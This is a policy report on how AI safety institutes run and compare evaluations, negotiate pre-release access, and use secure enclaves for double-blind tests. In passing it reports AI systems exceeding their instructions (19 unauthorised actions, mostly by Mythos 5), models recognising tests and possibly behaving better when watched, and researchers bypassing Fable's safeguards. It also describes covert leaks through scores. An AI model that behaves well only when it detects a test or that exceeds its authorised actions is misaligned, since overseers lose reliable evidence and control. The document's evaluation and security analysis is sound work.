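The institutes measured how often each agent did everything correctly and safely, and their headline figures were within five percentage points of each other on five of the six combinations of agent and scenario set. The exception was Model B on the scenarios Singapore designed, where Singapore measured 58.3% and South Korea 35.0%. On the share of these runs that were fully correct, leaving safety aside, Model B would have ranked first in Singapore's tests and last in South Korea's. Yet in both institutes' runs, Model B met more of the individual correctness criteria than either rival. Both also found it by far the safest of the three, with no leaks or other safety failures in 60 of 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in South Korea.

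### The Network's guide

NAAIMES's July 2026 guide turns many of these lessons into instructions. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure, and why, before they begin, and should always grade every model's answers by the same rules. Whether they should also use identical prompts depends on their purpose. Testers comparing how models respond to one prompt must use the same wording for all of them, while testers looking for each model's best performance may have to adapt it. Under this rule, the American and British reading scores from the pilot would both be legitimate, provided each team stated its purpose.

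A tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may be fitting them to those particular questions. NAAIMES therefore suggests dividing the tasks into three separate groups. The tester explores with two to five tasks, refines the method on 70–80%, and takes the reported score only from the remaining 20–30%. Testers should also check automatic graders against human judgement on a sample, begin with small trial runs, and investigate any large difference from published scores. They should keep complete logs and record the settings and code version so that a second tester can find the cause of a disagreement.

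The guide leaves open what a tester with little money should do first, and whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice. AISI summarises some members' own proposals on these and other questions. France's institute recommends starting with light tests and going further only if they show something relevant to a decision. Singapore's discusses how to test a complete product instead of the model alone. Members also disagree about how flexible a standard report template should be, and have not settled whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm (AISI listed both questions in February).

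Much of this is based on American guidance. CAISI had already issued a draft on automated evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. NAAIMES took its three principles for designing a test from that draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. It also refers readers to the draft for details on code and agents. NIST said in February that the members' first points of agreement reflected many of CAISI's efforts. A laboratory that follows one text will therefore satisfy much of the other, which helps if it has clients in several countries. But the Network's guide cites a draft, so the two texts could differ more if CAISI revises it.

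### Shared software

Testers can avoid some differences by running the same program. Inspect, the British institute's open-source software, sends tasks to a model, handles errors and records what happens. A tester can change the model, the tasks or the grader without rewriting the rest. In February 2025, Britain used it for 800 runs of Cybench tasks and 130,000 of the French prompts, and other members examined the logs with the same tool. For the July exercise, Britain proposed code to translate each model provider's format into Inspect's standard terms.

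Testers who share software still have to choose its settings, and similar settings in two programs may not mean the same thing. South Korea built its 2026 test on Inspect and capped runs at 150 messages. Singapore used its own program and capped runs at 60 steps, each of which could involve several messages. On the Korean scenarios, Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs because they did not finish within the limit, while South Korea excluded none. If the unfinished runs were the hardest, excluding them would have raised Singapore's scores.

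### When a gap is only chance

Even two testers with identical methods will rarely get identical scores. Suppose two institutes each draw 150 tasks at random from the same large pool. One finds that a model solves 62% of its tasks, and the other finds 54%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 150 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 150) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points.

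Statisticians usually want a gap of about twice the standard error before they rule out chance, and this one is only 1.4 times as large. If there were no real difference between the institutes, they would still get a gap of 8 points or more about one time in six. The 95% range for the true gap runs from about −3 to +19 points, so the institutes have tested too few tasks to tell whether there is no difference or a large one.

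To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points, each institute would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.08² ≈ 590 tasks,

provided the two samples are independent. Running more attempts at the same few tasks is a poor substitute, because a model that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. Ten attempts at each of 15 tasks reveal much less about the model's general ability than one attempt at each of 150.

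Institutes need fewer tasks to detect a difference between their methods if both run the same ones. Neither can then have drawn an easier set by luck, so any difference in scores must come from the method or from random variation between runs. Suppose that, of 150 shared tasks, the model succeeds at both sites on 75, only at the first on 18, only at the second on 6, and at neither on 51. The scores are still 62% and 54%, but the standard error of the difference falls to 3.2 points. If the sites were equivalent, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. With this much agreement between sites, about 195 shared tasks would be enough to detect an 8-point gap, instead of 590 at each site. The institutes should first compare the logs of the 24 tasks on which their results differed.

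The 23-point gap between Singapore and South Korea has a standard error of at most about 9 points, so by the same reasoning, chance probably does not explain it. Some caution is still sensible because this was the largest of six gaps, and making more comparisons raises the likelihood that at least one gap will look large by chance.

NAAIMES's advice on dividing up the tasks is also less suited to small samples. If an institute with 150 tasks reserves 30% for the final score, that score is based on only 45 tasks, and a score of 62% then has a standard error of about 7 points. The guide acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute numbers matter more. An institute with a small test should probably refine its method on other material and keep nearly all its own tasks for the final measurement.

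### Agreement and accuracy

A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the tester claims. Two institutes can get exactly the same result and both be wrong. After the pilot teams corrected their programs, all three scored Llama at about 95% or 96% on school mathematics, but their agreement gave them no information about whether the model was dangerous.

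The July 2025 exercise shows how testers who share a flawed method can all get the same wrong result. In the strand on leaks and fraud, an agent given a harmless job failed if it refused the job or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless jobs ended in execution failures. A low pass rate therefore reflected lack of skill as well as unsafe behaviour, and a second institute using the same definition would have mixed the two in the same way. In the cybersecurity strand, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores, in which case every institute using that environment would have made the same underestimate.

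A model's ability to recognise a test is harder to deal with. Some agents in the July exercise remarked that they were in a simulation, and one carried out a request to invent a false identity while warning against doing so in real life. Baek and colleagues saw such remarks rarely, and in only one scenario, which involved booking flights. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and NAAIMES concedes that nobody yet has a settled way to measure this. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, ten countries could run that test and all get reassuring results without learning how the model behaves in ordinary use.

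### One common suite or deliberate variety

These weaknesses affect how much governments should standardise. A single shared test suite saves money and keeps scores comparable. It also makes it much easier to find out whether one institute has made a mistake, because they all run the same tasks.

Testers also have a reason to vary their methods, because separately designed tests are less likely to share a flaw. A developer can tune a model to one suite more easily than to several, even if the testers keep the questions private, and a model may learn to recognise a familiar scenario. For this reason, Singapore and South Korea built separate programs to observe the same problem under different conditions. Their agreement that Model B was the safest agent is more convincing than it would have been if one institute had copied the other's program, although both relied on the same grading model.

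Governments need both shared tests and independently designed ones. If every institute ran a common core of perhaps 200 tasks in the same way, governments could see whether their laboratories can reproduce one another's work, though the laboratories' general competence needs separate checks. For each serious danger, at least two institutes should also design their own tests, with different tasks and graders. These separate tests cost more, so they make most sense where a government might restrict a model based on the results.

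Officials should decide beforehand what to do if the separate tests disagree. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, even if it fails in other tests. The institutes should therefore check the logs to make sure that the model did not cheat, and then use the highest sound result, because an average would hide the ability. If the tests measure how often a model leaks data or deceives its users, two different rates may both be accurate for the conditions in which each institute tested. Officials then have to find out which test was closer to the way people will use the model.

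## Getting access to models before release

Even an institute with sound methods is limited by how much access the developer gives it. Some testers get the product that customers use, while others work inside the company as it develops the model. Deeper access supports firmer conclusions, but the developer has to reveal more confidential information and spend more time.

### What each level of access can show

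The lowest level of access is the public interface, either the website or the API (which lets other programs send requests). A tester who gets this access before release can learn what an ordinary customer, or an attacker of similar skill, could do with the finished product. But if the model refuses a request, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the answer.

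Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Tests of Fable mainly measure how well the safeguards hold, while tests of Mythos come closer to measuring what an attacker could do after getting past them.

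Governments therefore ask for versions with the safeguards switched off. NIST (2026) reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards for 122 test runs and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). AISI said that this set-up did not reflect commercial use. The result is good evidence that Mythos 5 sometimes exceeds its instructions, but testers would have to repeat the tasks with the safeguards on to estimate how often customers would see this.

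Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary of it. The full text can help a tester work out whether a model that attacked the wrong computer had misread its instructions or ignored them, and whether it suspected it was being tested. But a model can leave out something that influenced its answer, so testers cannot rule out misconduct just because the reasoning looks innocent.

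A tester who has the weights can train the model further to see whether a modest effort brings out hidden abilities or stops it from refusing requests. This further training is the best guide to what a thief could do with the model. The tester can also study the activity inside the model for signs that it detects when it is being tested, although the methods are immature. Running a frontier model takes expensive computers, so a small institute may prefer to let the developer keep the weights and run the experiments. The institute then has to trust that the developer ran them as requested.

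Even with the weights, an evaluator cannot tell how the company trained the model or what its staff use it for. An evaluator embedded in the company can read training records and internal incident reports, question engineers, and check whether the developer left bad results out of its safety report. This is especially valuable when a company uses a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. But the evaluator may come to depend on the company's goodwill, and sees so many secrets that the company will want a say in what the evaluator publishes.

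| Level of access | What the developer risks revealing | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The abilities of an unreleased product | Some days or weeks before launch |
| Safeguards off | A version that would help any attacker who gained access to it | Preparing the version and vetting its users |
| Written reasoning | Text that rivals could use to train their own models | Little extra |
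| Weights | The whole model, permanently if someone copies it | Weeks or months to prepare a secure site |
| Embedded evaluator | Training methods, plans and internal failures | Staff time throughout development |

Developers have sometimes gone well beyond the lowest level of access without any law requiring it. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several early versions of its classifiers, which the two institutes attacked on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Ticong, Anthropic also gave government researchers internal security information and models at several stages of development, and changed its defences in response to what they found. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the partnership well.

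### Agreement, contract or law

AISI relies on voluntary agreements for access to models before release. These are quick to make, and a developer that trusts the testers may share things that legislators would not have thought to require. In return, the developer gets skilled testing and a good relationship with a government. If a developer refuses, the institute can only wait for a public release, which some models never have, and then use the product as a customer would.

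A contract makes the developer's promises legally binding. The institute could claim damages if the developer broke them, but a court would probably decide the case long after the model was released. A government has more leverage if it buys AI services from the developer and makes access for testers a condition of the purchase.

Legal power is the only one of the three that works against an unwilling developer. The European Commission, for example, can demand access and fine a company that refuses. But testers who rely on compulsion will probably have to deal with the company's lawyers and get little more than the law lists. A developer can also avoid most of this pressure by keeping a model out of the European market.

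None of the three gives a foreign tester much protection if the developer's home government objects. A contract normally cannot require a company to break its own country's law. A company facing an American ban on access and a European demand for it would have to violate one of them or withdraw the model from Europe, so the European testers might never see it.

Under the American testing scheme, the White House order already gives the US government 30 days of access to a model before other partners get it. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House has no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies will know the details, so a foreign institute would have trouble planning around the review.

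### The suspension of June 2026

The executive order created only a voluntary scheme, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used separate export control powers to impose a licence requirement on two models.

Anthropic received the US government directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

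The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the researchers had shown that a safeguard could fail, but not that Fable gave attackers anything new. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued that the government had a legitimate reason to worry if users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, because Anthropic itself had judged the version without strict safeguards too dangerous for public release.

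On 26 June, the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI said the same day that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting access to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not "like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

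The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised to give US agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed (Cyber Security News, 2026).

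Lawyers still disagree about whether export law applies here. The weights never left the United States, and foreign users only sent requests to American servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the government treats a foreigner's use of the model as a "deemed export", as if the company had handed over controlled technical knowledge. On that reading, a British official in London would need an American licence to test a model, and so would a French scientist working for an American laboratory. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the order made no exception for foreign testers.

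### The dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it beforehand. It was the first Anthropic model the institute had missed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times learned of this from unnamed sources, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to the letter, as reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. This restriction does not fully explain the decision, because AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to American organisations.

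AISI could try Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, but only with the safeguards that Mythos 5.1 lacks. Its testers could therefore see what the public would get, but not everything the underlying model could do.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The White House did not reply to either outlet, and the companies declined to comment. The evidence for the request is good because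 it comes from officials in both governments, but neither government published the wording of the request.

Nobody has established how far the companies complied. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three models launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. De Zoete noted in the letter that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

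The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is a Google model, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not name the other models being tested. He spoke of working with the US government to "retain" access, without saying that Britain had lost any, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, The Straits Times reported, so the public confirmation of restored access came from Britain.

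The United States wants to test models at home first for security reasons. A model that is good at hacking may find weaknesses in US government systems, and officials want to fix them before more people can use the model. Each additional tester is also another possible source of leaks. Australia's disclosure that week of the breach of its government website strengthened the argument. The senior administration official told Politico that US review had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early test of Astra is consistent with this, because US agencies may have tested the model first.

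Britain replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders", in a government statement that Business Standard quoted. A second team may also find faults that the first one missed, and AISI had already done useful work on Anthropic's safeguards. If AISI gets a model only after launch, it can still find problems, but the developer can no longer fix them before anyone is exposed.

The security argument justifies giving US agencies a head start, but it is a weak reason to make a close ally wait until launch day, when British defenders would get the model at the same time as many possible attackers. Narayan himself warned that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

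### Embedded evaluators and tests by rivals

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described OpenAI's offer as employee-like access for independent evaluators, but named no evaluator, starting date or terms. Both companies later signed the White House accord, which promises an external auditor, and the Paris call, which promises some independent testing. These commitments are weaker, because a company could meet both without giving anyone an employee's access.

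The pledges also leave open whether a foreign government could supply the evaluator. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from its models, so a British scientist embedded there would have lost access too. A foreign institute needs consent from both the US government and the developer to place someone inside an American company.

The two companies were also discussing a legally binding agreement to test each other's models but had not yet completed it, according to a report by The Information that Rai relayed on 22 September. Each would use the other's API to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to search thoroughly, although each might test the other less rigorously to avoid retaliation.

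The reported terms would do little for governments. They cover only models already on sale, so the tests would come too late to influence a release. After the tests, neither company would keep the other's data. This protects trade secrets, but a regulator might have no logs for checking a disputed result. The companies could solve this by letting an independent body hold the records.

### What an access agreement should contain

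An agreement should identify the exact version of both the model and its safeguards. Before Fable returned in July, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. Results from an early June test would therefore have been inaccurate for the July product, even though the underlying model was the same. The agreement should require the developer to report such changes and let the institute repeat part of its test.

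The agreement should also set when testing starts and how long it lasts, and leave time to fix any problems found. Suppose US agencies take 30 days and British testers need 20. If the British wait for the Americans to finish, the developer cannot launch until day 51. If they start on day 11, both teams finish on day 30, and the Americans still get a ten-day head start. This would work only if the US government accepted the overlap, so the two governments should agree on the timing between themselves.

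If the institute will test a version with safeguards off, the parties need to list which safeguards the developer will remove, who may use that version and where. The institute should also get the normal version so that it can run the same tasks on both. If it needs the model's full written reasoning, the agreement should state this separately, because the developer may otherwise supply only the summaries that customers see.

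The institute also needs the right to report its findings. At a minimum, it should be free to warn its own government immediately about a serious danger and to state publicly whether it had enough access to reach a conclusion. The developer may ask it to remove trade secrets, but should not be able to veto an unfavourable finding. A government can also stop its own testers from publishing. According to the Center for AI Safety, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after the June executive order.

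Finally, the developer should give notice before it withdraws access, perhaps 30 days, and let the institute finish any test under way and keep its results. Its government could make this impossible by issuing an order with immediate effect, as happened in June, but the developer can still promise to say at once, where the law allows, whether it is acting on a legal order, an informal request or its own decision. Bloomberg reported that AISI received no explanation when it did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Knowing the reason helps an institute decide whether to negotiate with the company or have its ministers contact the US government.

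## Testing together without exposing state or company secrets

Every joint test exposes both sides to irreversible losses. A company cannot recall a model once someone has copied it, and a state cannot take back what a rival learns from its test questions about weapons.

### What each side has to protect

A developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and noted that governments increasingly see the security of weights as a national security matter. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights, or of the code that runs them, can be highly sensitive.

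Outside testing carries dangers besides theft by a dishonest tester. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists seven kinds of security risk. Some, such as accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended, can arise even when everyone involved is honest.

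A state's main secret is often in the test questions. A good question about a nerve agent may show which step of making it is difficult, and a hacking task built around an unpatched flaw in government software reveals the flaw. If a tester sends such questions through the developer's ordinary interface, they reach the company's servers in readable form. Even harmless questions lose their value as tests if they end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

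Test results are sensitive for both the developer and the state. A log of how a model broke into a simulated power company shows which defences failed and could serve as instructions for an attacker. The developer needs those details to fix the model, but the state would like as few people as possible to read them.

### Where rivals could work together

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked how far such risks should limit cooperation between states like the United States and China. They describe four risks. Joint safety work could advance AI's abilities, including harmful ones, everywhere, or help a rival catch up with the leader. It could also expose sensitive information, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or give a malicious partner a chance to do harm, for instance by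 planting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in shared software.

They judge that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification research and written protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly confirms claims a party has already made, so it should uncover few new abilities, although an inspector in a data centre may learn about its hardware and security. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, record what all sides already know. Infrastructure is riskier because partners could use a computing cluster built for safety research to develop dangerous systems. Joint evaluations can reveal what a state knows about weapons and how to get the best performance out of a model, and they may give partners privileged access to the model.

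The ranking has exceptions. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing general test software such as Inspect, or in jointly testing whether models produce false or biased content. They rely on reasoning and historical parallels because governments had tried little of this cooperation.

Their view of protocols gained support in 2026, when the Network's members agreed on a long public guide to automated testing even while their governments were arguing over access to models. But the Network is not a group of rivals, and its guide avoids several of the topics most likely to involve secrets.

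The argument for caution about sharing evaluations is stronger than it was in 2025. Developers train agents by having them attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding success, so a simulated network with an automatic grader can be used for training as well as testing. Bucknall and colleagues thought that evaluations were unlikely to advance AI directly because a test measures an ability without improving it, which is true of a list of questions but not of such a network. A state that gives one to a rival may be helping it build AI that is better at hacking.

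The division between rivals and allies has also become less dependable. The American export order of June 2026 shut out British testers along with everyone else abroad. Anyone designing a sharing scheme should therefore assume that a current partner may lose access or have to follow another government's orders.

### Three tiers

A workable scheme would sort each item by what a hostile reader could learn from it that they could not easily get elsewhere. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides gained from preventing accidents and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

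The table applies this rule to the main items in a testing programme. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can carry out attacks.

| Item | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Open to all | It contains no secrets, and outsiders can find its errors |
| Statistical methods and report formats | Open to all | Most are already public, and every state gains when others measure accurately |
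| Language tests: instructions and sample questions | Open to all | Countries need them to build versions in their own languages |
| Language tests: the questions that count | Shared among allies | Developers could train on them |
| Simple hacking puzzles based on published flaws | Open to all | Attackers can already study the flaws |
| Realistic cyber ranges | Shared among allies | A rival could use them to train a model |
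| Copies of real government networks, or tasks using unrepaired flaws | Kept national | They show an attacker where to strike |
| Biology questions based on published research | Shared among allies | A well-chosen set can guide a reader through scattered knowledge |
| Biology questions based on intelligence | Kept national | They reveal what the state knows and perhaps how it found out |
| Nuclear weapons questions | Kept national | The questions themselves may contain classified design knowledge |

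Governments already follow parts of this scheme. Britain released Inspect openly in April 2024 and signed its agreement with the United States the same month. UK AISI describes the agreement as covering shared access to models, which belongs in the allied tier. When the Network tested agents in 2025, even the cybersecurity tests used tasks from public benchmarks. Those tasks were enough for studying methods, but the exercise provides no evidence that ten countries could keep a shared test set secret.

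The scheme could fail if officials are too cautious. They are more likely to get into trouble for sharing too much than too little, so they may put anything about weapons or hacking in the national tier and leave only trivial tests in the open one. Countries outside the alliance would then have good software but no important tests to run on it. A review date for each item would help. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, the task built on that flaw could move to a more open tier. Items can't move to a more restricted tier, because a government can't take back what it has shared.

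Allies can still get some benefit from a national test. The state that owns the questions can run them and report only whether the model exceeded a level the state considers worrying, although its allies would have to accept the result without seeing the evidence. If the model belongs to a foreign company, the state also has to run the questions without showing them to the company, which secure enclaves may make possible.

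### How a test in an enclave works

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner cannot read while it runs. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a design in which a test has six steps.

1. The developer and the tester agree on the program that will run the test. Each can build it from published source code, or ask someone it trusts to do so.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Whoever rented the machine can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
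3. The chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it, and this signed statement is the attestation. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the program it agreed to. It also supplies a random number for the statement, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.
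4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the tester sends the encrypted questions. Both must wait for the attestation, or they might send their secrets to an impostor.
5. The program puts the questions to the model and grades the answers.
6. Only the agreed score leaves the enclave. The enclave then shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

A developer may want to keep the code that runs its model secret, but a tester has reason to fear that hidden code will leak the test questions. Trask and colleagues let either side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside. The other side can then tell that the hidden parts do ordinary arithmetic, but not what the arithmetic is for.

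*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also publishes the result in a public log, together with the fingerprints of the model and the test. If the company later also serves customers from an enclave, they can check that the model answering them is the one that testers examined. This would interest a regulator because it would settle many arguments about whether an institute had tested an early version that nobody used, although the company would have to include its safeguards in the fingerprint.

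### What the trials found

Four trials between 2024 and 2026 show how far the technology has come. A model's parameters are the numbers that make up its weights.

| Trial | Model | Real secrets involved | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute, 2024 | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | None | 28 minutes, of which 71 seconds went on transferring data and running the test |
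| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | None | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | None | About 7% longer in ordinary running, 33% longer when recording the model's internal activity |
| Google, Singapore's institute and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size unpublished | The model and the questions | Under 5% extra computing, a figure taken from earlier work |

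In the 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the British institute's secret questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial took 28 minutes, and that people spent nearly all of that time writing and approving the test together on one call. Lawyers and security officers would probably need far longer to approve the use of real secrets. The trial also let the outside researcher see the model's architecture, which a developer would rarely accept.

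The Cambridge team used Amazon enclaves that could not use graphics chips, the fast processors that large models normally run on. The test therefore cost about 48 times as much as on an unprotected graphics chip and ran about 110 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues' summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but this compares ordinary processors with a graphics chip and leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. They expected protected graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times.

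At Cambridge prices, putting 600 questions to a model at 500 tokens each would cost about $17, so even this slow system could handle a simple test. But a test in which an agent attempted 40 hacking tasks ten times each, using 2.5 million tokens per attempt, would need a billion tokens. That would cost $58,000 and take one such machine about 17 years. The team also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the full version on a graphics chip. Other settings may explain part of this gap, but an official looking for dangerous abilities should avoid any set-up that weakens the model.

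The newer trials have overcome much of this slowness. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves could not span several graphics chips, but a year later Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran a very large model across eight. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the protected computers and so has an interest in good results, say the overhead varied with how often the graphics chips exchanged data with the main processor, because the computer has to encrypt every exchange. The chips themselves work at full speed. Recording the model's internal activity with existing software requires many more exchanges, so better software could remove some of the delay.

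Unlike these three trials, Google's pilot protected secret material. Gemini ran on a protected Nvidia chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry body MLCommons, and Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

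Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the method will matter most for cybersecurity and government tests. The pilot only partly supports this. The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, came out 14 months before Google announced the pilot (Epoch AI, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*), so Google risked much less than it would have with an unreleased flagship. The test also consisted only of prompts and answers. To test a hacking agent, the parties would have to put its tools and a whole simulated network inside the enclave and check the extra software for leaks.

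For now, an institute could reasonably use an enclave for private question sets and keep agent tests at a guarded physical site. Britain's technology department, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have a joint programme on the wider problem. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes research into new ways of protecting model weights and other sensitive assets.

### What can still go wrong

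Encryption hides the contents of memory, but an attacker may learn something from how a machine behaves, such as how long each operation takes. Engineers call this a side channel. According to the paper on the 2024 trial, large clusters would add to the danger, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works. Schnabl and colleagues also cite published attacks on the enclaves themselves, including one that tampers with how a computer addresses its memory. Parties can refuse to use a machine with a known weakness, since the attestation identifies its software, but they can't screen for a weakness that only the attacker knows about.

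Both sides must also trust the company that made the chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues accept that the lowest layers of software are closed and that leaked manufacturing secrets would break the whole system. They argue that these layers are the same for every customer, so the company hosting the machine can't use them to target one victim. This is less reassuring if a government can pressure the chip maker. The maker's certificates distinguish genuine chips from fakes, so a false certificate could be aimed at a single test. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese ministry would be unwise to put classified questions on their chips. The same problem affects proposals to use chips to check what rival states are training.

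In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model and hosted the machine, so the evaluators had to trust the chip makers not to help Google. A neutral host would be better. Running the test on chips from several makers lets each party choose which attestation to believe. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also weakens secrecy, since a single broken enclave is enough to leak the model and the questions.

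Repeated tests can leak information through the scores. A score on 150 questions has 151 possible values, so it carries about seven bits of information. A dishonest tester could hide instructions in the grading code that encode a little more information about the model in each score. A thousand runs could carry about 7,000 bits, or 900 characters of text. The compressed Llama weights come to about 32 billion bits, so nobody could steal them this way, but 900 characters might be enough to describe a secret design choice. A developer that sees the scores could also try to learn what the questions cover. It could submit one version of its model that refuses to discuss nerve agents and another that doesn't, and a difference in score would suggest that the topic was on the test. The parties should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, round the scores and keep a record of every attempt.

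The most serious practical weakness is that a score does not show why a model failed. The institutes in the Network's 2024 pilot explained their differing mathematics scores by sharing logs, which would have been impossible if only the scores had left an enclave. The agreement could let only the tester read the full answers, then show the developer selected failures that need repair. Pour Demain's design goes further by letting auditors study the model's internal activity, with controls on what they take away. Each addition makes the result more useful but also creates another way for secrets to leak.

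Secret questions may also weaken the case for an EU fine, because the developer's outside experts would have good reason to object to a score based on questions they could not read.

### Building tools with a rival

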